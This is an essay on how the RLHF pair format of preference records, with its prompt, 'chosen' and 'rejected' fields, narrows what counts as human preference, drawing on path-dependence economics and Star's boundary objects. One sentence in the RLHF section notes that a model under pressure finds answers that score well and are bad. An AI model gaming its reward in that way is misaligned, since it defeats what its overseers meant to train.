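# How shared annotation tools and dataset formats shape what AI alignment research counts as human preference

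## What a preference record is and why its format matters

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, much of the evidence about what people want comes from people who read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Each stored judgment is a preference record. It is usually laid out in the pair format, which has fields for the prompt (the request), the "chosen" answer and the "rejected" answer. Researchers share files of these records and train models on them.

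Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain the field to statisticians with one record as their running example. It comes from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma" and nothing else. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was true as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source because political positions change. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. In the pair format that is the whole record: the prompt, GPT-4's answer under "chosen", the two-word answer under "rejected". (Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the manual for a set of training programs, has an even barer one: "The sky is", with "blue" chosen and "green" rejected.)

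One answer is out of date because Zuma left office in 2018, but the answers also differ in length, tone and caution. The record has no field for which of these differences influenced the annotator, the person paid or invited to judge. An annotator who cared about accuracy therefore leaves the same record as one who just liked the polite caveat.

The record also can't show that an annotator found the two answers equally good or both bad. The annotator must pick one anyway, or the judgment is dropped from the file. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, the chosen answer is often not correct. It is only better than the alternatives shown, and sometimes every answer shown is wrong. The record leaves out how much better the chosen answer was, and for whom. GPT-4's caveat might suit a student writing an essay but irritate someone doing a pub quiz.

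A record's format also affects how much it shows about who gave the preference. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes feedback from 1,500 people, with every rating linked to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile of the participant. Reducing the data to three columns removes that link, and most datasets never had it in such detail. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), an outside analyst typically finds prompts, answers, a label for the preferred answer, often a timestamp, and only sometimes annotator IDs. The annotator's workload, breaks and earlier reading are usually missing. Their paper, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calls a preference label "a situated record of comparative judgment" rather than a direct measurement of quality.

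Every record leaves things out, and nobody would fill in a form that asked for everything. The omissions matter because of how researchers later use the file.

### From judgments to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people are predicted to prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known recipe, which OpenAI used for the InstructGPT models that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI started from GPT-3, a model that could continue a text but often ignored instructions, and first taught it the basics with demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts. The process then has three steps.

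1. **Collect judgments.** A team of 40 contractors compared the model's answers to the same prompt and ranked them. The resulting dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.
2. **Train a reward model.** This is a second model, which learns from the preference records to give any answer a single score. It should score the answers people preferred above the ones they passed over.
3. **Train the language model against it.** The language model writes answers to another set of prompts (about 31,000, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the model close to its starting point, because a model under enough pressure will find answers that score well and are bad.

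In the last step, the reward model scores the answers in place of all forty contractors, so anything they thought that was not recorded in the file cannot reach the language model by this route.

The link between a pile of choices and a score is the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model from 1952 for paired comparisons (a technique that psychologists had put on a mathematical footing in the 1920s). Write rA and rB for the scores of answers A and B. Then

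P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores one point more than B, exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that A wins 73% of the comparisons. If the scores are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the prediction is 1/2, or 50%. Training starts with the recorded choices and no scores, so the training program adjusts the reward model to make those choices as probable as it can. The penalty for each record is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. It is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen answer one point higher than the other, 0.69 if it scored them equally, and 1.31 if it scored the chosen answer one point lower.

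Only the gap between scores matters. Scores of 1 and 0 give the same 73% as scores of 101 and 100, an example of a general point made in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). This is a problem when an annotator thinks both answers are bad, because comparisons alone set no zero point. Even a perfectly fitted reward model has no score that means "unacceptable". Direct preference optimization, a popular later method, trains the language model on the records without a separate reward model. It has the same limitation because, as Liu and colleagues show, it follows from the same formula applied to the same pairs.

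The formula has one score for each answer and no term for the person choosing. Liu and colleagues point out that using it means assuming all annotators share one preference mechanism. If 73 out of a hundred people choose A, all hundred may lean mildly towards A and waver, or 73 may choose A every time while the other 27 choose B every time. Both groups produce a gap of one point between the scores. A gap of zero could likewise mean that all hundred people are indifferent, or that they are split into two groups of fifty who strongly dislike each other's answer. This difference hardly matters when the question asks for the name of a president, but it is most of what one would want to know when the question is about abortion.

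Statisticians can partly fix this by multiplying the gap by a number β specific to each annotator. If A scores one point higher, an annotator with a β of 2 picks it 88% of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. But β measures how closely someone's choices follow the common ranking, so a person with consistent but unusual views looks unreliable. Other models avoid this problem by giving each annotator or group a separate set of scores. Fitting any of these models to particular people requires knowing who made each choice, which the three-column pair format doesn't record.

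The same person may also judge differently from one day to the next. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider what happens if annotators' choices depend on their state at the time, such as fatigue or distress. Random variation in mood would average out over many records, but a strain shared by a whole workforce would not, and the reward model would learn its effects as if they reflected the quality of the answers. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but do not measure the effect. A full test would require information about working conditions that the public files mostly lack.

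### Three meanings of "preference"

The word "preference" covers at least three things in this literature, and people arguing about RLHF often conflate them. A *held* preference is what a person values and would stand by. A *stated* preference is what the person says when asked, on a particular screen with particular options. A *stored* preference is what the data file records of that answer.

The preferences annotators state can differ from the ones they hold for ordinary reasons. The standard pipeline assumes that each annotator has a preference about the answers and that the task captures it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute both assumptions in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever catches their eye. They also interpret the question differently. When asked which answer is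 more "helpful", one annotator looks for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on. All three may be sincere and consistent, but they have answered different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues think the assumptions plausibly hold where one answer is clearly better than the other, and the South African record looks like such a case. They worry about contested and unfamiliar questions, which matter most for alignment.

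A deeper complaint is that even an honest, stable choice is a poor guide to values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career before relationships, and who makes the same choices whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. A ranking of options records what someone chose but not why. When two communities disagree about free speech, each with reasons that the other could examine and perhaps accept, a system built on preferences records only that one ranks it above content moderation and the other ranks it below. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences can't be fundamental, because people construct them from their reasons and values.

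Stated and stored preferences differ too, and here the cause is purely clerical. In some early work at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, annotators marked their choice on an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The reward model then learned from a binary signal, Lambert reports. The annotators had said how much better the answer was, and the conversion threw it away. (Researchers call this step binarization: turning ratings, rankings or several scores into one chosen answer and one rejected answer.)

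Stored preferences can still be useful. An engineer can treat the reward model as a training target, find that the chatbot improves, and make no claim about anyone's values. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) recommend roughly this view of reward models in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. But they also find that the practice rests on an unstated premise that pairwise preferences can serve "as a basis of human values". Ouyang and colleagues were more careful in their work on InstructGPT, writing that their procedure fits the model to the "stated preferences" of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

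### Whether shared tools narrowed the evidence

So in 2022 researchers had clearly stated the difference between the preference a dataset stores and the one a person holds. Did shared annotation tools and file formats then lead them to treat the stored preference as the held one? And did that displace other evidence of what people want, such as written reasons, stated principles or group discussion?

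*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 91% did not refer to any specific group of people whose values the system should follow. Only 9% treated principles as the basis of values.

The 82% is a poor estimate for alignment research as a whole. The sample was built from four well-known papers, including InstructGPT, and the works that cite them, so the selection favoured preference methods. The readers agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 75% of the time on whether it defined value at all.

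Smart and colleagues attribute the narrow idea of preference to economics. Rational choice theory treated values as preferences, and preferences as something choices reveal, decades before preference datasets had a "chosen" column. Smart and colleagues also observe that many researchers default to off-the-shelf values that come with datasets and benchmarks, that several papers train or test on the same Anthropic dataset, HH-RLHF, and that practices may "ossify". The claim that the tools themselves narrowed the idea of preference is an inference from these observations, and the theory borrowed from economics might explain the pattern without it.

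Even if the tools did play a part, there are three quite different accounts of why the pair format has lasted. One is lock-in, where users keep a standard because each would lose more than they gained by leaving it. Lambert, describing how laboratories buy preference data, puts a smaller contract at around $500,000 and warns that data often goes stale and is wasted if it does not fit a team's existing training pipeline. A team that wanted written reasons beside each choice would have to pay for them and then rebuild the software that reads the file.

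The pair format may instead have become standard on its merits. People find it much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good answer, and training on such judgments works. OpenAI's labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Labelers who had supplied none of the training data preferred them at about the same rate. This result supports preference training more strongly than it supports the pair format in particular, because InstructGPT was compared with a model that had no such training, not with one trained on richer records. Even a format adopted on its merits could become hard to replace within a few years.

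Language models have taken over much of the judging that people used to do, but they often do it the same way, by comparing two answers and marking one as chosen. The pair format could therefore remain in use even without human annotators. It may also be a temporary convention that is already being replaced. Lambert now describes RLHF as just one part of post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned from raw text. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the training signal comes from checking whether, say, a mathematical answer is correct, rather than from anyone's preference.

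## How economists and sociologists explain standards that hold, 1985 to 2010

The pair format is a recent case of an old question, whether a standard lasts because it is good or because it is too hard to abandon. Economists debated this using the example of the typewriter keyboard. Sociologists studied a natural history museum and a piece of laboratory software that hardly anyone used, and they asked how a shared form affects the people who fill it in, a question economists mostly left alone.

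### How the keyboard settled

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, asked why the top row of letters on a computer keyboard still begins with QWERTY when nothing in a computer requires it. He thought only the layout's history could explain it.

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, built a writing machine in 1867 in which metal arms called typebars swung up and hit the paper from underneath. Typists couldn't see what they were printing. If they struck two keys in quick succession the bars could jam, and every later stroke then hammered the same letter onto the page until somebody lifted the carriage to look. Sholes spent six years shuffling the keys to make this rarer. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished off the layout. (They moved the R into the top row, according to David, which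 let a salesman rattle off "TYPE WRITER" without leaving it.)

For years hardly anyone bought a typewriter. The machine cost $125 in the middle of a depression, and at the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Some rival makers got rid of typebars altogether, which eliminated the jams. Their machines first came with the "Ideal" keyboard, which had DHIATENSOR in its home row, whose ten letters can spell more than 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s, as the mechanical reason for Sholes's QWERTY layout was disappearing, American makers were converging on it, and over the next ten years the main producers of machines without typebars offered it too.

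David traces this to touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. Typists who had memorized that layout needed machines that matched it, a dependence David calls technical interrelatedness. His second condition is economies of scale, meaning that the system became cheaper to use as it spread. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, learners had more reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave other offices more reason to buy them. The training was also hard to undo, and typists couldn't resell it as a firm could resell a typewriter, so David calls the investment quasi-irreversible.

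Makers who had done away with typebars could rearrange the keys for little money, but typists could not cheaply relearn, so the makers adapted to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a retrained typist could leave to work for someone else. David points out that the wartime US Navy, not an ordinary firm, finally tried retraining typists on a large scale.

David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". He judged it wrong by comparison with a rival keyboard layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. Navy experiments had apparently shown that typists who switched to Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days, but this evidence turned out to be the weakest part of David's account.

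### Lock-in with numbers

W. Brian Arthur, also at Stanford, worked out the mathematics. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no habit of keeping left or right. At first, people drive on both sides. Then one side gets ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, and everyone adopts it. Economists cite the later version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), which showed that an economy can settle in this way on a technology that is not the best one available.

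Douglas Puffert, an economic historian, illustrates the model with round numbers. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each permanently chooses one of two technologies, A or B. Half are type R, who would get 10 from A and 8 from B if there were no other users. The other half, type S, would get 8 from A and 10 from B. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for the next person.

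At first everyone takes their favourite. Write a for the number of people who already have A and b for the number who have B. A type S person abandons B when

8 + 0.1a > 10 + 0.1b, that is, when a − b > 20

| Earlier adopters of A and B | A is worth to type S | B is worth to type S | Type S takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | B |
| 50 and 40 | 13.0 | 14.0 | B |
| 80 and 58 | 16.0 | 15.8 | A |
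| 150 and 58 | 23.0 | 15.8 | A |

Type R people were already choosing A, so once A leads by more than 20 adopters, everyone chooses A. The lead then keeps growing, and nobody chooses B again.

Until that happens, the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running score of coin tosses. It always reaches 21 in one direction or the other eventually, after an average of 441 (21 × 21) arrivals. Someone who knew every person's tastes could confidently predict that one technology would take the whole market, but would have no better than even odds of predicting which. Early luck becomes permanent sooner when people gain more from matching each other. If each earlier adopter added 0.2 instead of 0.1, a lead of more than 10 would be enough, and reaching it would take about 121 arrivals on average.

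Small subsidies stop working after that. When A is 100 adopters ahead, a type S person gets 8 more from A than from B, despite liking B better, so a subsidy of 1 for choosing B would change nobody's choice. The outcome is different if popularity makes a technology worse, as with hydroelectric power, where the good dam sites run out. If each earlier adopter takes away 0.1 instead of adding it, a lead of more than 20 for A makes even type R people choose B. The market then stays split about evenly, whatever order people arrive in.

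Nothing has gone wrong in this version, since half the people are disappointed whichever technology wins. To get a bad outcome, Arthur used a second set of payoffs in which everyone has the same tastes. A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption. B is worth only 4 at the start but gains 0.3 with each adoption. The first person sensibly takes A, so does the second, and nobody ever adopts B. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19 to the next person, but B would have been worth 31 if all the others had taken it.

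This result depends heavily on the assumptions that people consider only what each technology is worth on the day they choose, that they can't wait, and that nobody owns either technology or has a reason to promote it.

### Was it a mistake?

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis first challenged the keyboard example in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), where they found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. Everyone who said otherwise seemed to cite a Navy study that hardly anyone seemed to have read. Neither the Library of Congress nor the National Archives could produce a copy. Liebowitz and Margolis eventually got one from an organisation called Dvorak International, and they described the study for general readers in *Typing Errors* (1996), published in Reason.

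In a Navy experiment, fourteen typists spent 83 hours learning the Dvorak layout and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Eighteen others had further training on QWERTY and gained 28%. But the experimenters compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which leaves out whatever typists learned during those tests. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging just the first four tests cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. They also found a later keyboard researcher's statement that Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the layout, had run the experiment.

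That refutes the ten-day claim, but it doesn't show that QWERTY is as good as any other layout. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis prefer put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6%, and Puffert reports an estimate of about 10% from the design researcher Donald Norman. On any of these figures, retraining the world's typists would waste money. Puffert accepts this, but notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's actual mechanism, the typing teachers. They argued that makers of other keyboards could have offered lessons with their machines, but didn't show that any did.

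Liebowitz and Margolis aimed their second attack at the theory. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they complained that economists were using "path dependence" for three claims of very different strength. They illustrated the three claims with home video recorders, where the VHS cassette beat Sony's Betamax.

1. In first-degree path dependence an early choice has lasting effects and does no harm. Suppose the two cassettes were equally good and VHS just happened to get ahead.
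2. In second-degree path dependence the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known it at the time. Suppose engineers discovered only years later how much better Betamax could become.
3. In third-degree path dependence people could have known of a better outcome and had a feasible way to reach it, and they still ended up with the worse one. Suppose most buyers preferred Betamax from the start, but each thought the others wanted VHS. Or suppose that everyone would gain by switching today, after paying all the costs, and nobody does.

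Only the last of these is a remediable error. Liebowitz and Margolis think the other two are everywhere and quite harmless to ordinary economics, and they doubt that anybody has found a real case of the last. (Video recorders aren't one, in their view. A Betamax cassette at first held an hour and a VHS cassette two, and people wanted to record films.)

They then asked what the people in Arthur's second example are supposed to know. If everyone knows the payoffs and expects many others to adopt, everyone takes B from the beginning. If no one knows the payoffs, choosing A was bad luck, not an error. The trouble arises only if someone knows the payoffs and does nothing, and that person is passing up a profit. Suppose a firm owns B. It has to pay the first adopter 6 to choose B over A, the second 5.7, and so on down to nothing after twenty adopters, for a total of 63. By the time B has 90 users,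 it is worth 21 more than an unused A, so the firm could recover the 63 from three customers.

The argument is good when someone owns the better technology but much weaker when no one does. Arthur assumed no one did, and Puffert thinks the builders of early railways were in that position. No one owned a track gauge, and no one foresaw that local lines would one day connect.

### David's reply, and the question of accident

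David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, rejected the three degrees altogether because they sort cases by how efficient the result is. For David, a process is path dependent if its history affects where it ends up even in the long run, whether the result is good, bad or indifferent.

David also thought the third degree defines the problem away. If everybody would come out ahead after paying every cost of moving, including the cost of getting everybody to agree, sensible people would already have moved, so he expected such cases to be "as scarce as hens' teeth". David and Arthur use "lock-in" to mean a situation that is stable because nobody can improve their own position by leaving alone. People may all know they would be happier elsewhere and still stay, because finding each other and moving together costs too much.

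Liebowitz and Margolis would reply that if switching costs more than it gains, staying is efficient. David answers that the cost of switching is itself a product of the path. Changing the keyboard would have cost next to nothing in 1875, but by 1985 it would have meant retraining many millions of people. The fact that switching isn't worth it now therefore doesn't show whether that cost was unavoidable. David adds that people usually patch a bad standard rather than let it get worse. The patches can keep the visible damage small but cost a good deal themselves, as with the old software that companies had to repair before the year 2000. On policy, David argues that governments shouldn't try to pick the winner, but that it can be worth delaying the moment when everybody commits until people know more about the options.

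The two sides agree that early choices persist and that abandoning them is often not worthwhile, but they disagree about whether to call that a problem.

Later evidence has weakened one part of David's original story, the idea that QWERTY owed its place to chance. Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), tested how well the layout prevented jams. Only neighbouring type bars were prone to clash, so a good layout gives them letters that seldom follow each other in a text. Kay counted how often letters on neighbouring bars follow each other in *A Tale of Two Cities*, using the arrangement of an 1896 Remington. QWERTY produced 158 of these risky pairs, about one every 860 words. An alphabetical keyboard would have produced 9,649, or one every 14 words, and Dvorak's layout 5,099, though the comparison is a little unfair to Dvorak, who was solving a different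 problem. Kay concludes that QWERTY succeeded on technical merit.

This is convincing for the early machines, but it doesn't explain why the makers of typewriters without typebars adopted the same layout, or why laptops still use it. Most likely, QWERTY was a very good solution to a problem in the 1870s, and David's three conditions kept it in place after the problem had gone. David had already said in 2000 that "accident" was a misleading word. The people who set these standards acted deliberately and for good commercial reasons, but they weren't thinking about the larger system that others would build on top.

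The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan also looked for the effect in laboratory market experiments and never saw people stay with an inferior product for long (quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys*, 2021). But such experiments leave out the condition that mattered most in David's account, the years people spend learning to touch-type.

### When the person who pays is not the person who gains

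British coal transport is a better example of lasting waste. Well into the twentieth century, British railways hauled coal in tiny wagons that the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked in 1915. Puffert describes later research by the historian Scott, who estimated that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. The railways couldn't simply switch to modern wagons because collieries and other firms owned many of the old ones, and the law obliged the railways either to carry these at fixed rates or to compensate the owners. A railway also wouldn't save much until most of the old wagons were gone. The problem lasted until the government nationalised both the railways and the mines after the Second World War, and a remedy then followed quickly.

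Everybody could see the problem, but foresight didn't help because the people who stood to benefit from a change couldn't order it. Puffert thinks this may count as a remediable error even by Liebowitz and Margolis's definition, depending on what it would have cost to change the law sooner.

Railway gauges show how such arrangements can end. By the 1870s North America had six gauges in wide use. Once enough freight needed to cross between regions, the companies cooperated and adopted a common gauge fairly quickly. Spain, whose gauge differs from France's, faced an estimated conversion cost of $5 billion and didn't convert. Wherever countries settled on one gauge, it was one of the earliest, although engineers have usually thought the most common gauge too narrow.

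### Converters

A converter can connect incompatible standards so that nobody has to switch. *The Economics of Gateway Technologies and Network Evolution* (1988), by Paul David and Julie Bunn, examines the early electricity industry, in which Thomas Edison's companies supplied direct current and their rivals supplied alternating current. Only alternating current could be sent long distances affordably, but cities were already full of direct-current motors and wiring. The rotary converter, which turns one kind of current into the other, let the new long-distance lines feed the old local networks. David and Bunn call devices of this sort gateway technologies.

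A converter makes a new standard easier to adopt, because people can start using it before the old one is gone. It also removes much of the pressure to retire the old one. New York's electricity company kept supplying direct current to a few customers in Manhattan until 2007. The appearance of a converter alone therefore doesn't show whether the old standard is being phased out or will last longer.

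Converters don't remove every obstacle to changing standards. The Apple IIc computer of the 1980s had a switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak, which saved typists the price of a new machine but didn't change their habits. Converters can also lose some of what they convert. A rotary converter wastes some energy as heat, and a converter for records can drop information that the receiving format has no place for.

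### One form, several purposes

A typist and an office manager want roughly the same thing from a keyboard, but many standards connect people who want quite different things. The economists' models do little to explain those standards.

Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer describe such a case in *Institutional Ecology, "Translations" and Boundary Objects* (1989), a study of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. The people who built the museum's collection together never agreed on what it was for. Joseph Grinnell, the first director, was studying how environments shape the evolution of species and needed animals with exact notes on where they had lived. Annie Alexander, who paid for the museum, wanted to preserve a record of California's vanishing wilderness, as did amateur naturalists, who also liked collecting. Trappers wanted money, and the university's administrators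 wanted a respected institution.

Star and Griesemer explain this partly by what they call boundary objects, of which they found four kinds. Each group can use a boundary object in its own way, but the object remains recognisably the same thing when it passes between groups.

- Repositories are ordered collections, such as a library or the museum's drawers of specimens. People take out what they need without having to discuss their reasons with anyone.
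- Ideal types are diagrams, atlases or general notions like "species". They describe no particular animal exactly, and their vagueness is what makes them useful to everyone.
- Coincident boundaries are shared outlines with different contents. The collectors' maps and the biologists' maps both showed California, but the first had trails and campsites on them and the second had ecological zones.
- Standardized forms are common ways of writing things down, so that people who work far apart produce records somebody else can combine.

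The forms matter most here. Grinnell could not teach every trapper his theory and did not need to. He standardized the method without trying to change people's motives, giving strict instructions on how to preserve an animal and what to write down about it, such as the date, place and habitat. A collector who had never heard of the theory could then send back a record that an ecologist could use.

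Such a form works by leaving out local uncertainties. A collector might have been unsure which side of the ridge the animal came from, or have found it only because a farmer chased it out of a barn. Star and Griesemer count this omission as one of the form's advantages, since records from many collectors could not otherwise be combined. But Grinnell decided which details didn't matter, and a collector who found other details interesting had nowhere to record them, except perhaps in the margin.

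### Infrastructure

When a form has worked well for long enough, people stop noticing that it was a choice. Star and Karen Ruhleder described how this happens in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996). They studied the Worm Community System, software for biologists who study *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long roundworm. It was meant to combine genetic data, publications and the informal notes that laboratories sent each other. The developers visited laboratories, asked people what they wanted and built it. The biologists said they liked the system, but most didn't use it.

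The reasons were practical. The system needed Unix workstations, and many laboratories had Macintoshes. Installing it took skills that a biology department might not have, and young researchers who learned Unix to use it spent time on something that would not advance their careers in biology. Gopher and then the World Wide Web were less tailored to worm biologists, but ran on the computers they already had.

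Star and Ruhleder concluded that whether something is infrastructure depends on how people relate to it, not on what kind of object it is. Water pipes are infrastructure to the cook who uses them but not to the plumber who repairs them. Star and Ruhleder list eight properties of infrastructure, including that it sits inside other arrangements, reaches beyond a single site and embodies standards. Three of the eight bear most directly on whether people notice a standard.

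Infrastructure grows on an installed base and inherits the strengths and limits of what is already there. David makes a similar point about typewriters, and Star and Ruhleder use the same example. Generations of typists learned QWERTY, the computer keyboard inherited QWERTY's limits, and office furniture then inherited the keyboard's.

People also learn infrastructure as part of becoming members of a group. Outsiders have to ask how it works, and people become insiders partly by finding it too obvious to ask about. The economists' models don't include this process. In Arthur's example, type S people still prefer B even as they adopt A. Star and Ruhleder describe people who no longer think of B as an option. If that has happened, asking users whether they are content with a standard will tell you very little.

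Infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks down. People think about a server when it crashes or a bridge when it is closed. A good way to study a standard is therefore to look for cases where it failed someone.

### What the form has no place for

"Boundary object" became a very popular term, and Star thought people were using it for nearly anything that two groups understood differently. In *This Is Not a Boundary Object* (2010) she set limits on the term. Almost any object can be interpreted differently, so a boundary object must also have grown out of the needs of work that the groups do together. The groups must also move back and forth between a loose version they share and the sharper versions each makes for its own use. Star also thought the idea is most useful at the scale of an organisation's work, and it doesn't explain much when applied to a single word or a national flag.

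Moving back and forth between the common version and the working versions is awkward to manage. Sooner or later an administrator or a professional body tries to merge them, so that everybody fills in the same boxes and means the same thing by them. If this succeeds, the boundary object becomes a standard.

Standards don't fit some people and cases. Star and Geoffrey Bowker called these leftovers residual categories: "other", "none of the above", "not elsewhere classified", or no box at all. They look small from inside a system because the system can't count what it can't describe. The 2000 US census was the first to let people tick more than one race, and 6.8 million did. Earlier censuses had recorded such people under a single category. In Star's account, people in the leftover category may then start making shared objects of their own, which somebody later tries to standardize, and the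 cycle repeats.

In the economic models, pressure for change comes from users who would prefer the other technology. Star's account adds to David's that pressure can also come from people the standard doesn't describe, who may not be users at all.

A 2026 proposal adds the possibility of a "counterfeit" boundary object, whose users do not notice that they mean different things by it. Grinnell, by contrast, knew that trappers did not share his interest in evolution and designed his forms accordingly. People using a counterfeit think they agree, and they can cooperate just as smoothly, so smooth cooperation is no evidence that they understand one another.

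### What each theory predicts for preference data

Neither the economists nor Star and her co-authors wrote about preference data, so applying their theories to it is an inference. Still, each theory implies something one could look for.

- If David's lock-in applies, teams keep the pair format after their original reason for it has gone. People who would like to record more name the cost of rebuilding software or retraining staff as the obstacle. Small incentives achieve little, and when change comes it comes to many teams at about the same time.
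- If the format is a remediable error, somebody had already shown that another format was better and affordable, and the teams who could have moved together did not.
- If it won on merit, it beats richer formats in tests at equal cost, and teams with no old software to protect choose it too.
- If converters are at work, people collect ratings, rankings or reasons and then run a script that turns them into pairs. Collection becomes richer while the training files stay the same.
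- If the preference record is a boundary object, annotators, annotation companies and engineers use it for different purposes, know that they do, and keep fuller versions for themselves. If it is a counterfeit one, each group gives a different account of what "chosen" means and expects the others to agree.
- If the format has become infrastructure, newcomers learn it as simply what preference data is, papers seldom give a reason for using it, and discussion of it clusters around failures.
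- If it has residual categories, many annotators use options such as "both bad" or "cannot compare" as soon as someone offers them. Without those options the same judgments turn up as skipped tasks, deleted rows or apparently random choices.

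## What people were allowed to answer, 1927 to 2022

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone gave 266 students a list of crimes arranged in pairs and asked them to underline the more serious crime in each pair. The 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, made 171 pairs. A student who thought two crimes equally serious had to underline one anyway, even if that meant guessing.

Psychologists had long asked people to compare weights or tones, which can be checked with an instrument, but no instrument measures the seriousness of a crime. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone proposed measuring such qualities by how much people disagree about them. Suppose a crime strikes people as more serious on some occasions than on others, and these impressions scatter around an average in a bell curve. Nearly everyone will agree on the order of two crimes that are far apart, and opinion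 will divide more evenly the closer the crimes are. The share of people who pick one crime over the other therefore gives the distance between them. A share of 50% means no distance, 84% means one unit and 98% means two, where a unit is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions.

This is why it made sense to require students to guess. Those with no opinion about a pair of crimes split roughly evenly, which correctly puts the two crimes at the same point on the scale. But this works because 266 people judged the same pairs. In the datasets used to train chatbots, one person usually judges each pair, so guesses can cancel out only across many different pairs.

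Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, the statisticians whose 1952 formula RLHF relies on, had food tasting in mind. One of their examples compared pork from pigs fed corn with pork from pigs fed corn and peanuts. Tasters may use a 10-point scale differently, so that one's 7 is another's 5, but they mean much the same thing by "this one tastes better." Bradley and Terry also showed how to analyse groups of judges separately, in case their tastes differed. Their formula did not allow ties, but other statisticians published versions that did in 1967 and 1970, so the mathematics for an "about the same" button existed long before RLHF.

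In these measurements, each question named a quality, such as seriousness or flavour, and the result described only how one group of people ordered a list of things by that quality.

### Doubts about reading preferences from choices

From the late 1930s, many economists made the bolder claim that a person's choices are all anyone needs to know the person's preferences. Amartya Sen attacked this view in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), and in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) he discussed someone choosing a slice of cake. Offered a small slice and a medium one, the person takes the small one. Offered a small, a medium and a large, the person takes the medium one. These choices seem to show that the person prefers small to medium and also medium to small. In fact, the person wants as much cake as possible without taking the biggest piece, a rule nobody could find by looking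 at either choice alone. An annotator might likewise judge two answers differently once a third appears on the screen.

Sen argued in *Rational Fools* (1977) that people also choose what they like less because they have promised to or think they ought to, which he called commitment. A paid annotator who follows an instruction they disagree with is doing this, though that is an inference from Sen's argument and not a claim he made.

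Albert Hirschman, in *Against Parsimony* (1984), added that people have preferences about their preferences. A smoker who lights a cigarette may wish not to want it, but lighting it shows only that the smoker wants it. Lambert and colleagues place Hirschman among a minority of economists who think preferences, if they exist, are prohibitively hard to measure. On this view, a model of someone's preferences is accurate only for a particular task in a particular setting. They find no trace of this view in RLHF.

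They argue more broadly that RLHF combines parts from several fields, each with assumptions that made sense in its original field. Philosophers supplied the idea that people have preferences, and Jeremy Bentham and later Frank Ramsey supplied the idea that preferences can be quantified. "Reward" comes from the psychology of animal learning, where a higher reward marks a better action. The methods for maximizing reward come from control engineering, where engineers can define success exactly, for example as moving a machine with the least energy. These methods assume that the same action in the same situation earns the same reward every time. But people change their minds, and a reward model merges the preferences of people who disagree with each other.

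This history of ideas traces where the assumptions came from but does not measure any harm they did. Whether they do harm depends on how badly they fail in a given experiment, and in the first of the founding experiments they were very nearly true.

### Two video clips and four keys

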